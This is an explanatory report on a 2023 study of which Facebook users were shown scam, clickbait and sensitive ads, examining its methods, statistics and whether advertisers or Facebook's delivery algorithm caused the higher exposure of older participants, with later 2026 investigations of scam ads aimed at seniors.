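# Problematic Advertising and Its Disparate Exposure on Facebook: the 2023 study by Muhammad Ali and colleagues

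## What did the study ask, and how did it collect and classify the ads?

Facebook makes its money mainly by selling advertisers access to particular people. An advertiser describes the audience it wants, and Facebook's software decides who in that audience sees the ad, so every user sees a different mix. Most of the ads promote ordinary goods and events. Others are scams, hide what they are selling to get clicks, or promote things like gambling and expensive loans that harm a few of the people who see them.

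In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) asked which categories of ads people find problematic, whether some people see more of those ads than others, and, if so, whether advertisers or Facebook are responsible. They recruited 132 US Facebook users who let them record the ads on their computers for three months. Muhammad Ali, Alan Mislove and Piotr Sapiezynski worked at Northeastern University in Boston, and Angelica Goetzen and Elissa Redmiles worked at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. They presented the results in August 2023 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference.

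The last question is the hard one, because advertisers and Facebook both have a hand in choosing who sees an ad.

### How an ad reaches a user

The advertiser first chooses which users are eligible to see an ad, a step called ad targeting. It can select people by age, gender, location, or interests that Facebook infers from their behavior. It can also upload a list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers (a "custom audience"), or ask Facebook to find users who resemble the people on such a list (a "lookalike audience"). If the advertiser leaves the settings alone, which is called default targeting, every US adult on Facebook is eligible. The advertiser then sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks or sales, and Facebook checks the ad against its content rules, partly by machine.

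The next step is ad delivery, in which the platform chooses which eligible users actually see the ad. Each time a slot opens in someone's feed, Facebook runs an auction among the ads that person is eligible to see. Instagram, which is also owned by Meta, explains on a help page that the ad with the highest "total value score" wins. The score combines the advertiser's bid, an estimate of how likely the person is to take the action the advertiser wants, and a rating of the ad's quality that draws on signals such as people hiding it, so the highest bid can lose. Ali's (2023) dissertation, *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, which includes the Facebook study as a chapter, quotes Facebook telling advertisers that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions".

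Delivery optimization refers to these machine-learned predictions of relevance and their effect on who sees which ads. For example, an advertiser might promote a dubious investment course with default targeting. The budget covers a tiny fraction of US adults, so Facebook has to choose among them, and it favors the people its models predict will click. If older users clicked on similar ads in the past, Facebook will show this one to older users, even though the advertiser never asked for them. Ali and collaborators had found evidence of this mechanism in earlier experiments, which the dissertation also reports. They bought job and housing ads with broad targeting and found that Facebook delivered them unevenly by gender and race.

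Meta has rebuilt much of its ad delivery system since the study's data collection ended in 2022, so the study's results describe the older system. Meta (2024) described a new first stage that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand before other models rank them, and reported that advertisers were leaving more of their audience selection to its automated tools. Meta (2025) introduced GEM, a large prediction model that learns from people's activity histories as well as attributes such as age and location. Meta (2026) reported that it now trains GEM at the scale of a large language model. Advertisers still define an audience and the platform still selects who within it sees each ad, but the platform now does more of this work.

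### Why the researchers needed people's own feeds

Facebook, Google and other platforms publish searchable libraries of ads, which journalists and researchers have used to investigate political campaigns and scams. But these libraries don't record which ads each person saw. If 3% of all ads are clickbait, a library can't show whether everyone sees a little of it or a few people see it constantly. In *All Things Unequal*, an earlier workshop paper from the same project, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues argued for collecting ads from individuals for this reason. They added that the libraries leave out some ads, and important information about the rest.

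The workshop paper covered 41 people who had contributed ads for two to five weeks, and 3,200 ads that the researchers had labeled by hand. Exposure already varied widely, with clickbait making up a quarter of one participant's ads, compared with an average of one in 35. Ali and colleagues could not say why, since they had not yet analyzed any targeting information. They had also decided which ads were potentially harmful without asking the people who saw them. The full study analyzed targeting information and asked participants about the ads. It also had three times as many participants and ten times as many labeled ads, and it added a separate category for deceptive ads.

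### The panel

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and through ads on Facebook. They used a screening survey to select people who used Facebook for at least ten minutes a day on a desktop or laptop, in Chrome or Firefox, without an ad blocker or anonymous-browsing software. Participants could earn up to $60: $5 for joining, $15 for each month and $10 for finishing.

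Of the 184 people who enrolled, the study counted 132 as active, meaning that they contributed at least 30 ads over their three months. All the results concern these 132. The study calls all the ads one participant saw, broken down by category, that person's "ad diet." Thirty ads is a low threshold, because a single ad makes up more than 3% of the ad diet of someone who contributed only 30.

Ali and colleagues wanted equal numbers of participants from every combination of age, gender, race and education, so they admitted people on a rolling basis, but they still recruited too few from some groups. The table compares the active panel with the 2020 US Census.

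| Group | Active participants | Share of panel | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71 | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Men | 59 | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Born before 1980 | 44 | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Born in 1980 or later | 88 | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| White | 82 | 62.1% | 75.8% |
| Black | 32 | 24.2% | 13.6% |
| Hispanic | 16 | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Asian | 16 | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Bachelor's degree or above | 81 | 61.4% | 32.9% |

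(The racial and ethnic groups overlap, because one person can belong to more than one.)

The panel was younger and much better educated than the country as a whole. The age gap is probably larger than the table suggests. The census figures for the two age groups add up to only 81.4%, presumably because they leave out children. If so, the older group makes up about 59% of adults, rather than the 48% in the table. The study deliberately overrepresented Black and Asian users to help with comparisons between groups. Hispanic users were underrepresented, and all findings about them are based on 16 people.

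Attrition also differed by age. Of the 50 older participants (born before 1980) who enrolled, 44 stayed active, compared with 88 of the 134 younger ones. I expect heavy desktop use explains part of that gap, but these counts alone can't confirm that.

### What the researchers recorded

The researchers collected the ads with a browser extension adapted from Ad Observer, a New York University tool that collects the ads Facebook users see. Their version also attached a random ID to each participant's ads and displayed a monthly survey. Facebook's terms of service forbid automated collection, and the team accepted that risk. Between November 2021, when the first participants joined, and September 2022, when the last finished, the extension logged 165,556 impressions (single showings of an ad) of 88,509 different ads. About 94% of the impressions came from the active participants. Only about 5%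 of the ads appeared more than three times to the same person.

For each ad, the extension also saved the data behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" feature, which shows users how the advertiser selected them. Earlier research had found these explanations incomplete because each listed only one targeting criterion. Ali and colleagues found that Facebook had since improved them, and the explanations for 62.7% of the ads with interest targeting listed more than one interest. However, Ali notes in the dissertation that users still see only the criteria they matched, which may not be everything the advertiser specified.

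The team then submitted each ad's targeting details to Facebook's advertiser interface, which estimated how many monthly users matched them. The larger the eligible audience, the more room Facebook has to choose who sees the ad. Ads aimed at custom audiences have no estimate because Facebook doesn't give outsiders estimates for those audiences. The researchers also used the targeting data to identify ads with default targeting, and their case about Facebook's own role depends on those ads.

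Finally, the researchers surveyed participants each month about ads from their own feeds. Each survey showed a participant up to 35 ads, with at most five from each of seven categories so that rare kinds of ads were included alongside common ones. The surveys covered 8,701 ads in all, according to the slides for Ali and colleagues' conference talk. For each ad, participants ticked any reasons they had for disliking it, such as that it seemed like a scam, was irrelevant or advertised an objectionable product, and then any reasons for liking it. Nearly all the options came from a list that Eric Zeng, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner drew up in a 2021 study of "bad" ads. The second question included the option "I do not like this ad", and the researchers counted an ad as disliked when a participant ticked that option.

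### Sorting the ads

The researchers had to categorize the ads before running the surveys. They built their categories from a month-long pilot with seven people in 2021, then revised them against Facebook's advertising policies, government rules and earlier research. Each month they randomly sampled up to 200 ads per participant for labeling, for a total of 32,587. They removed 2,558 ads for research studies, which were unusually common because some participants had joined the panel through such an ad. The shares below are based on the roughly 30,000 ads that remained.

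| Category | What it covers | Example | Ads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Everyday products, services, events and news | A sale | 20,596 | 68.52% |
| Healthcare | Health, fitness and wellness | Gym equipment | 3,564 | 11.86% |
| Opportunity | Jobs, housing and education | A degree program | 2,267 | 7.54% |
| Sensitive: financial | Financial products under extra Facebook rules | A credit card | 1,429 | 4.75% |
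| Clickbait | Ads that withhold key facts or sensationalize | Celebrity gossip | 1,182 | 3.93% |
| Sensitive: other | Other topics under extra rules, such as alcohol and weight loss | An online slot machine | 631 | 2.10% |
| Deceptive | Scams, false claims and predatory practices | "Guaranteed" monthly income | 542 | 1.80% |
| Political | Candidates, laws and causes | A campaign ad | 263 | 0.87% |
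| Potentially prohibited | Content that Facebook's rules appear to ban | Multilevel marketing | 253 | 0.84% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an ad could carry several labels. Ali and colleagues call some ads "potentially" prohibited because only Facebook can rule on its own policies.

Based on the survey answers, the study classifies deceptive, clickbait, potentially prohibited and sensitive ads as problematic. Sensitive ads account for about half of the labels in this group, and many of them are for credit cards, savings accounts and other legal products that may benefit the viewer. A figure for "problematic ads" therefore includes many ads that are not scams.

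Classifying an ad as deceptive took the most work. Annotators had to visit the page it linked to, look at the advertiser's Facebook page, and read reviews there and at the Better Business Bureau, an organization that collects complaints about US companies. In one case, several reviewers reported that a promised rebate had never arrived. Annotators did not label an ad for a sketchy product deceptive without evidence of deception, and they left 122 ads uncategorized, often suspicious offers that nobody could verify. The study therefore probably undercounts scams, but its written definition of deceptive ads also includes "overly pushy or manipulative ads", which is a looser test.

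The researchers avoided machine learning for this job, on the grounds that software could not do that kind of checking. They labeled the first two months of ads themselves and hired two students for the rest. Every month both students and Ali labeled the same 5% of the ads, and the team went over its differences if agreement was low. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

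An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. Because an ad could have several labels, two annotators could partly agree. The study measured their disagreement on an ad as the number of labels only one of them chose, divided by the number of different labels they chose between them. If one chose healthcare and clickbait and the other chose only clickbait, the disagreement was one half. The final alpha was 0.726, so the annotators disagreed about 27% as much as they would have by chance. By the usual convention, that is "substantial" agreement. But alpha was calculated across all labels, and deceptive ads made up under 2% of the total, so it gives little idea of how reliably the annotators identified them.

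For most of the analysis, Ali and colleagues reduced each ad to one label. Where an ad had several, they kept whichever came first in this order, which roughly follows the severity of Facebook's restrictions:

potentially prohibited > deceptive > clickbait > sensitive > opportunity > healthcare > neutral

An ad for "5 Steps My Clients Use to Overcome Anxiety" fit both healthcare and clickbait, so it counted as clickbait. All four problematic categories outrank the others, so any ad with a problematic label went into the problematic group. The rule can still reduce the count for a lower-ranked category. For example, a misleading loan ad counts as deceptive and is left out of the financial total.

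### What the data leave out

The extension worked only on computers, so the researchers had no data from Facebook's mobile app, though they suspect that similar ads appear there. They labeled a random sample of just over a third of the ads they collected, which should make the estimates of each participant's ad diet noisier but not biased. They excluded political ads because people's reactions to them are hard to measure and other researchers had already studied them closely.

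Two other gaps matter more for determining responsibility. The researchers could not see what advertisers paid, so they could not rule out that some groups saw more of an ad because the advertiser spent more to reach them. They also lacked participants' full ad settings, which let users remove an interest or block an advertiser. Earlier studies found that 10% to 19% of users change those settings.

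## Which ads did people dislike, and who was shown more of them?

In Ali and colleagues' monthly surveys, participants reported disliking about half of the ads labeled deceptive, clickbait or potentially prohibited, and about three in ten neutral ads.

| Category | Share disliked |
|---|---|
| Potentially prohibited | 50.0% |
| Deceptive | 49.2% |
| Clickbait | 49.0% |
| Sensitive | 43.6% |
| Opportunity | 31.9% |
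| Healthcare | 31.1% |
| Neutral | 29.2% |

Participants disliked the top four categories significantly more often than neutral ads. The small differences between neutral ads and opportunity or healthcare ads could be due to chance. When the researchers compared each category with the next one down, they found only one clear drop, between the non-financial sensitive ads and opportunity ads, so they grouped the top four together as problematic ads. People may still dislike some of the four more than others. The paper's sample sizes imply only about 170 answers on potentially prohibited ads and 300 on deceptive ones, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference between those two.

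Despite a gap of 20 percentage points, the effects are small by the usual standard. The study used Cohen's ω, which measures how strongly two classifications are associated. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Across all categories ω was 0.15, and for each problematic category against neutral ads it was between 0.07 and 0.13. An ad's category is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular person will dislike it. Neutral ads are also far more common, so if the survey rates held for all the labeled ads, only about a fifth of the ads people disliked would be problematic.

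### What people disliked about them

The survey took its list of reasons for disliking an ad from a 2021 taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, who had found that people were especially likely to dislike online ads they described as deceptive, clickbait, ugly or politicized. Ali and colleagues used odds ratios to show which complaints on the list set each category of ad apart from neutral ads.

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that participants called 20% of the neutral ads they disliked scams, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The study's odds ratio for "scam" was 1.64, so the odds for problematic ads would be 0.25 × 1.64 = 0.41, which corresponds to 29%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The models also accounted for the other reasons a participant ticked, and for some participants complaining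 more than others.

This table lists the complaints that were significantly more common than for neutral ads.

| Category | Complaints, with odds ratios |
|---|---|
| All problematic ads | Scam 1.64, clickbait 1.47, irrelevant 1.34 |
| Deceptive | Clickbait 2.46, scam 1.97 |
| Clickbait | Clickbait 1.98, scam 1.47 |
| Potentially prohibited | Unclear what is being advertised 1.89 |
| Sensitive: financial | Irrelevant 1.57, scam 1.45 |
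| Sensitive: other | Dislike of advertiser 2.10, scam 2.08, dislike of product 1.73 |

People complained about the design of problematic ads no more often than about the design of neutral ones. They may well dislike ugly ads, as Zeng and colleagues found, but ads for ordinary products can be ugly too.

Ali and colleagues conclude that participants often mistrusted problematic ads and recognized their deceptive nature, but the odds ratios only partly support this. Participants were about as likely to call an ad a scam if it was for alcohol, gambling or weight loss as if annotators had judged it deceptive. Judging by the sample sizes, the models cover only ads that participants disliked, including 146 deceptive ones, so they can't show what share of all deceptive ads participants recognized. The researchers also tested 80 odds ratios without correcting for the number of tests. Seventeen were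 significant, and chance alone would produce about four, so some of the weaker results in the table may be false positives.

### Does dislike measure harm?

Participants did not dislike about half of the deceptive ads. Perhaps some of those ads were mild cases, since the definition included pushy advertising as well as fraud. But an effective scam also appeals to its target. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warns about this in *Are ads on social media vetted or checked for scams?* (2026), which describes a shopper who trusts an ad for a half-price designer bag because it looks real and appears in the feed. *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads That Hit Seniors*, an article on the consumer privacy site All About Cookies, repeats an NBC News example of a 79-year-old woman who nearly fell for a scam ad and asked her granddaughter, "If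 this was a scam, why would it be on Facebook?"

The survey may overstate how well people spot scams, because participants looked at an ad again and saw "it seems like a scam" as a possible answer, a hint they don't get while scrolling.

Dislike can also overstate harm, because people dislike many ads that don't harm them. The harm an ad does can also depend on who sees it. Ali and colleagues cite research by Liza Gak and colleagues, who found that weight-loss ads had bad emotional and physical effects on people with a history of eating disorders. The Facebook study did not look at whether, for example, gambling ads reached people with gambling problems.

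How much this matters depends on the category. The case against deceptive ads is based mainly on what the annotators found when they checked the advertisers, so it would hold even if every participant had liked the ads. Facebook already acts against clickbait and prohibited content under its policies. But it allows sensitive ads, which make up about half of the group, and the study counts them as problematic largely because participants disliked them.

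Money lost would be a more direct measure of harm, but the study did not record clicks, purchases or losses. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, reports national FTC figures, which cover fraud of every kind, not just ads. People aged 60 and over reported losses of $600 million in 2020 and $3 billion in 2025. Older adults also reported the largest individual losses, which Novak attributes to their greater wealth. If that is right, the same exposure to scam ads could harm older people more than younger people, because those who fall for one may have more to lose.

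### A few people saw most of the scams

On average, 12% of the ads a participant was shown were problematic and 71% were neutral. The median share of problematic ads was 10%, but some participants had more than three times that share, or nearly one ad in three.

Deceptive ads were concentrated among fewer participants than healthcare or neutral ads. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the impressions of deceptive ads, compared with 47 for healthcare ads and 60 for neutral ads.

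To put one number on this unevenness, Ali and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

G = average difference between two participants ÷ (2 × average per participant)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone sees the same number of ads and close to 1 if one person sees them all. It was 0.48 for neutral ads, so the impression counts of two participants picked at random differed, on average, by 96% of the mean. For deceptive ads it was 0.69, and the average difference was 138% of the mean.

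| Category | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.48 |
| Opportunity | 0.59 |
| Healthcare | 0.60 |
| Sensitive: other | 0.62 |
| Sensitive: financial | 0.65 |
| Clickbait | 0.66 |
| Potentially prohibited | 0.67 |
| Deceptive | 0.69 |

Even the neutral figure is far from zero, mostly because some people use Facebook much more than others, so the researchers used it as their baseline. But part of the remaining difference is due to chance, because the problematic categories are rare. The labeled sample contained 542 deceptive ads, or about four per participant. If Facebook had distributed them at random, some people would still have seen one or none and others eight or more. Chance has little effect on the neutral figure because there were about 156 neutral ads per participant.

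By a rough calculation, if people's exposure to deceptive ads depended only on how much they used Facebook and on chance, the Gini coefficient would be around 0.55. Chance would then explain about a third of the gap between 0.48 and 0.69, and something else must explain the rest.

Whatever concentrates deceptive ads among some users may not be specific to scams. The "neutral" category covers everything from shoes to local concerts, so someone who sees few ads for one may see many for the other, which can even out their total. Ads for a single hobby might be as concentrated as the deceptive ones. Ali and colleagues observe that problematic ads were personalized to a similar degree as other kinds. The harm is different, though, because deceptive ads can cost people their savings.

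### Older participants saw more problematic ads

To find out who had the worse ad diets, the researchers used linear regression, which estimates the difference associated with each characteristic while holding the others fixed. Their model for problematic ads, with shares in percent and differences in percentage points, was:

predicted share = 12.0 − 6.4 (if a woman) + 2.5 (if Black) − 0.2 (if Asian) + 2.3 (if Hispanic) + 1.0 (if a college graduate) + 5.1 (if born before 1980)

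The starting point of 12% is the model's prediction for a white, non-Hispanic man born in 1980 or later without a bachelor's degree, because none of the terms apply to him. It happens to match the panel average. For an otherwise identical man born before 1980, the model predicts that 12.0 + 5.1 = 17.1% of the ads he sees will be problematic, a share about 43% higher.

Ali and colleagues describe this in the paper as "5.1% more", which readers could take as a rise from 12% to 12.6%, but their talk slides correctly give the gap in percentage points. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 8 points, so the older man's predicted share could plausibly be from 14% to 20%, even if the 12% is exact.

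Separate models for each category show where the 5.1 points come from.

| Category | Baseline share | Difference for older participants (points) | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.8% | +1.1 | 0 to 2 | Yes |
| Clickbait | 1.2% | +1.7 | 1 to 3 | Yes |
| Sensitive: financial | 7% | +1.7 | −1 to 4 | No |
| Sensitive: other | 2% | +0.9 | 0 to 2 | No |
| Potentially prohibited | 1% | −0.3 | −1 to 0 | Yes |
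| All problematic ads | 12% | +5.1 | 2 to 8 | Yes |

The paper's text gives the clickbait difference as 1.3 points, but its table gives 1.7. The table is almost certainly right, because the parts add up to 5.1 only if the figure is 1.7. The figure for Black participants in the same column is 1.3, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

Scams and clickbait together account for 2.8 of the 5.1 points. That is a small share of all the ads a person sees, but a large increase from a low baseline. The model predicts that each makes up more than twice as large a share of the older man's ads as of the younger man's, although the baselines are too uncertain for the exact ratio to be reliable. Sensitive ads account for another 2.6 points, but neither kind shows a significant age difference on its own, and many of the financial ones are for ordinary bank products. The 5.1-point gap is therefore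 good evidence that older participants saw more of the ads classed as problematic, but weaker evidence of how much more harm they faced.

The age gap hardly changed when the researchers added participants' awareness of Facebook's privacy settings to the model, so a difference in awareness probably doesn't explain the gap.

### Differences by gender, race and ethnicity

The gap between women and men was larger than the gap between age groups. The share of problematic ads was 6.4 percentage points lower for women than for men (with an interval of 4 to 9 points), and financial ads accounted for 4.5 of those points. No other category showed a significant difference on its own. Under the model, 10.7% of the ads shown to a woman born before 1980 would be problematic, compared with 12% for the younger man. That comparison depends on the model's assumption that age makes the same difference for men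 and women.

It is hard to say whether men or women were worse off, because the financial ads that men saw more often ranged from high-interest loans to savings accounts. Seeing more of them gives a man more chances to take on bad debt, but also to find a better account. A woman who sees fewer is safer from the loans but may never hear about the account, and missing out on an ad was the harm in the team's earlier experiments with job and housing ads. The financial category also leaves out payday loans and strongly worded debt-relief guarantees, which count as deceptive. Without separate figures for useful and predatory products, the gender gap can't be read as a disadvantage for men.

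Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait, with an interval of 0 to 2. The estimated share of problematic ads overall was 2.5 points higher for them, but the interval ran from −1 to 6, so the difference could be due to chance. They also saw 3.8 points more opportunity ads, such as those for jobs and degree programs. These ads can be valuable, though the category includes for-profit universities.

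For the 16 Hispanic participants, the only significant difference was in potentially prohibited ads, whose share was 0.7 percentage points lower. The estimated share of all problematic ads was 2.3 points higher, but the interval, from −3 to 8, is too wide to support a firm conclusion. When the researchers also accounted for awareness of privacy settings, the estimate for financial ads rose from 3.6 to 4.8 points and became significant. That result is fragile because the group is so small and the significance depends on including one extra variable.

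The paper's abstract says that "older people and minority groups" were especially likely to see problematic ads. Across all the ads participants saw, the evidence is much stronger for age than for minority status. The overall age gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, while the clickbait result for Black participants only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers tested 36 demographic differences in these models, again without correcting for multiple tests, so about two could be expected to meet that threshold by chance. The same caution applies to the age difference in deceptive ads. The abstract's claim about minorities also relies on a result for Hispanic participants that appeared only among ads with default targeting.

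### Evidence from 2026 on scam ads and age

Later investigations have found scammers targeting older Facebook users on a much larger scale. In 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *Scambook*, a report on ads that promise older Americans fake benefits from Medicare, the federal health insurance program. One ad used a fake video of Oprah Winfrey to offer an allowance for food, rent and gas. CCDH estimated that Meta earned $14.3 million from such ads.

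Ads from 30 of the most active scam accounts drew an estimated 215 million views in a year, according to the Alliance for Retired Americans' *Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads on Facebook* (2026). Users aged 65 and over accounted for 73% of those views, according to All About Cookies, or about 157 million, though many people will have seen several ads. Meta told NBC News that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

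The 73% figure doesn't show that scam ads in general go to older people. Most people on Medicare are 65 or over, so anyone selling fake Medicare benefits wants an older audience, and an honest insurer's Medicare ads would skew old too. A study of student loan scams would presumably find a young audience. To show a general skew, researchers would have to compare the audience for scam ads on every subject with the audience for other ads. Ali and colleagues could do this on a tiny scale because they recorded ads of all kinds, but CCDH couldn't because it started with the scams.

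Fake gun permits are a somewhat better test, because people of all ages own guns. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation, investigated ads for a national concealed carry permit that does not exist. ISD's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) identified more than 20 pages that together spent over $3.1 million on these ads on Facebook and Instagram. The ads reached millions of users and often targeted older people and veterans. One slogan featured a "Grandmother Mary Johnson" who got her permit online. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes a similar pattern among 63 scam advertisers that spent $49 million on political ads, which often targeted older people with offers of fake government benefits. Both investigations are good evidence that scammers seek out older users. But an advertiser's choice of audience only partly determines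 who sees an ad, and neither investigation measured how often older and younger users saw scams of all kinds.

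## Did advertisers or Facebook's algorithm cause the differences?

Advertisers and Facebook's algorithm probably both contributed. Advertisers limited who could see many of the ads, but even among ads open to every US adult, older participants saw a higher share of problematic ones. Ali and colleagues conclude that Facebook's delivery optimization caused at least some of the differences between groups. The evidence for this is fairly good in the case of older people and clickbait, but much weaker for scams.

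### How advertisers chose their audiences

Advertisers used age more than any other targeting setting. They set an age range for 49.7% of the ads, selected people by interest for 26.9%, used a custom or lookalike audience for 25.6% and chose a gender for 12.1%. One ad can combine several settings. They left 21.2% of the ads on default targeting.

Ali and colleagues then compared age targeting across the ad categories. Advertisers included older people more often for deceptive, clickbait and financial ads than for neutral ads. The researchers take this as evidence that advertisers use age targeting to reach older people with scams and clickbait. For potentially prohibited ads, advertisers more often excluded people over 45, which is consistent with older participants seeing slightly fewer of them.

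The result could also arise without advertisers seeking out older people. An ad open to all adults counts as including older people, so a category can include them more often because more of its advertisers keep the default age range. If every scam ad used the default and half of clothing ads had an upper age limit of 54, scam ads would include 60-year-olds twice as often as clothing ads.

The way the researchers collected the ads could also exaggerate the difference. Every ad in the data had reached at least one participant, and an ad that reached a 60-year-old must have had age settings that included 60-year-olds. If Facebook delivered scams disproportionately to older participants, the settings of the scams in the data would include older ages more often, even if scammers chose ages the same way other advertisers do. Some scammers do seek out older people, as the later investigations of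 fake gun permits and government benefits found, but the age settings in this study are weaker evidence of that than they appear to be.

### What advertisers left to Facebook

The researchers also used Facebook's estimates to compare how many people were eligible to see each ad. Facebook estimated that it had 267 million adult users in the US.

| Category | Median eligible audience |
|---|---|
| Clickbait | 168.2 million |
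| Sensitive: financial | 153.9 million |
| Neutral | 117.9 million |
| Healthcare | 83.4 million |
| Potentially prohibited | 82.6 million |
| Sensitive: other | 49.9 million |
| Opportunity | 36.8 million |

Each of these categories differed significantly from neutral ads. The paper reports no such difference for deceptive ads.

The larger an ad's target audience, the more choice Facebook has over who sees the ad. If an advertiser can afford to reach 100,000 people, Facebook picks about one in 1,700 from the median clickbait audience and one in 500 from the median audience for non-financial sensitive ads. Facebook has plenty of choice in both cases. But the size of an audience doesn't show who is in it or how Facebook chose among them, so these figures can only suggest a possible cause of the differences.

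In every category, advertisers used lookalike audiences, which Facebook builds from an advertiser's list, more often than lists of contacts. They used lookalike audiences for up to a quarter of the non-financial sensitive ads, which include ads for gambling and weight loss. Ali and colleagues write that advertisers have little influence over who is in these audiences.

An earlier experiment suggests that lookalike audiences, which Facebook builds by finding users who resemble the people on an advertiser's list, can strongly skew who sees an ad. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues uploaded lists of 10,000 voters, requested lookalike audiences and showed those audiences a plain ad for Google's search engine. A list containing only men produced an audience that was over 99% male, and a list of people aged 65 and over produced a mostly older one. Facebook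 also had a version of the tool that ignored age and gender, which it had built for housing, job and credit ads after a lawsuit. Its audiences were almost as skewed, because other information about people can stand in for their age. A scammer could therefore upload a list of past victims, most of them old, and get an older audience without choosing an age. Both the scammer's list and Facebook's matching would have caused that result.

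### The test with default targeting

To isolate Facebook's influence, Ali and colleagues reran their regression using only the ads with default targeting. The outcome was now, for example, the share of clickbait among the default-targeted ads a participant saw. Every adult was eligible for these ads, so advertisers' audience settings could not explain a difference between groups.

The table gives the share for the same baseline group as before, then the differences for four groups in percentage points. Asterisks mark significant differences.

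| Category | Baseline | Older | Women | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problematic ads | 19.1% | +7.7* | −5.9* | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Deceptive | 1.4% | +1.1 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +2.8* |
| Clickbait | 2.3% | +4.1* | −0.3 | +1.1 | −2.1 |
| Sensitive: financial | 13.3% | +3.4 | −4.6* | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| Sensitive: other | 0.9% | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Potentially prohibited | 1.3% | −0.3 | −0.6* | +0.2 | −0.9 |

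The model predicts that problematic ads make up 26.8% of the default-targeted ads the older man sees, compared with 19.1% for the younger man. The older man's share is 40% higher, close to the 43% difference across all ads. If advertisers' age settings had been the main cause of the gap, removing the ads with those settings should have shrunk it. The gap barely changed, which is the study's best evidence that Facebook's delivery contributed.

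However, more than half of the 7.7-point age gap comes from clickbait, and most of the rest comes from financial ads, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap for deceptive ads was 1.1 points, the same as across all ads, but here it was not statistically significant. The study therefore neither establishes nor rules out that delivery optimization steered scams toward older people.

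Financial ads made up almost twice as large a baseline share of ads with default targeting as of all ads. Facebook's rules may be one reason. By 2019, as part of the settlement of several lawsuits, it had stopped letting advertisers target credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, so a credit card company that used default targeting may have had few alternatives. Those rules also make it harder to blame advertisers' gender settings for men seeing more financial ads.

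The paper's abstract bases its conclusion about Facebook on the finding that 22% of problematic ads had no specific targeting. The similar figure in the body of the paper, 21.2%, is the share of all ads with default targeting. Together, the figures suggest that problematic ads were about as likely as other ads to have default targeting, but neither measures how much of the unevenness Facebook caused.

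Advertisers had set no audience for 21.2% of the ads, where the age gap was 7.7 points. By a rough calculation, those ads account for about 1.6 points of the 5.1-point age gap across all ads, or about a third. The true fraction could be much smaller or larger, because the 95% confidence interval for the 7.7-point gap runs from 2 to 13 points. Facebook may also have contributed to the rest, since it chooses who sees targeted ads too.

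### Small numbers and many comparisons

If 21.2% of the labeled ads had default targeting, each participant saw only about 50 of them, so one ad is about 2% of a typical participant's total. The clickbait gap of 4.1 points is therefore about two extra ads for each of the 44 older participants.

The Hispanic result depends on even less data. There were 16 Hispanic participants, and 2.8 points is about 1.4 extra deceptive ads each, or 22 in all. Since a few people saw most of the deceptive ads in the study, two or three Hispanic participants with unusual feeds could have produced the whole difference. Ali and colleagues say that delivery optimization "independently skews" scams toward Hispanic participants, which is too confident given so few people and ads. The result is still consistent with finding no significant difference across all ads, because a gap of 2.8 points in a fifth of the ads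 would add only about 0.6 points overall.

The researchers also conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them, because the gap was significant across all ads but not among those with default targeting. Yet the estimated gap barely changed, from 1.3 points to 1.1. There were fewer ads in the default-targeted group, so the confidence interval was wider, from −2 to 4 points, which is too wide to detect a gap of that size. The result therefore can't show whether Facebook or advertisers were responsible.

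The table's six models contain 36 demographic comparisons, including those for Asian participants and college graduates. Six were significant at the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. Older participants' gaps in problematic ads and in clickbait, and the Hispanic gap in deceptive ads, also met a stricter 1% threshold. Ali and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, reasoning that each model has a different outcome. But anyone who picks out the significant results across all six models is still choosing from 36 comparisons. The most common strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.14%, and probably none of the six would pass.

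Such a correction may be too harsh, because the outcomes overlap. The researchers also found a similar age gap across all ads, with much stronger evidence, while the Hispanic result has no such support. The two age analyses share some ads, so neither independently confirms the other, but the age gap is unlikely to have arisen just from testing many comparisons.

### What else could explain the gap?

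When an ad uses default targeting, the advertiser's audience settings can't explain differences in who sees it, but the ad's design might. A scammer who wants older customers can put a retired couple in the picture, leave the audience open and rely on Facebook to find the people who respond. The advertiser also chooses the campaign's goal. If the goal is clicks, Facebook shows the ad to people who tend to click, and they may not be the same people it would reach if the goal were views.

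Prices also affect who sees an ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same ad for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach, so low-budget campaigns lose the auctions for them. Older users could see more clickbait for a similar reason. If ordinary advertisers bid less to reach them, a clickbait advertiser with a small budget will win more of those auctions, even if Facebook predicts the same interest from everyone.

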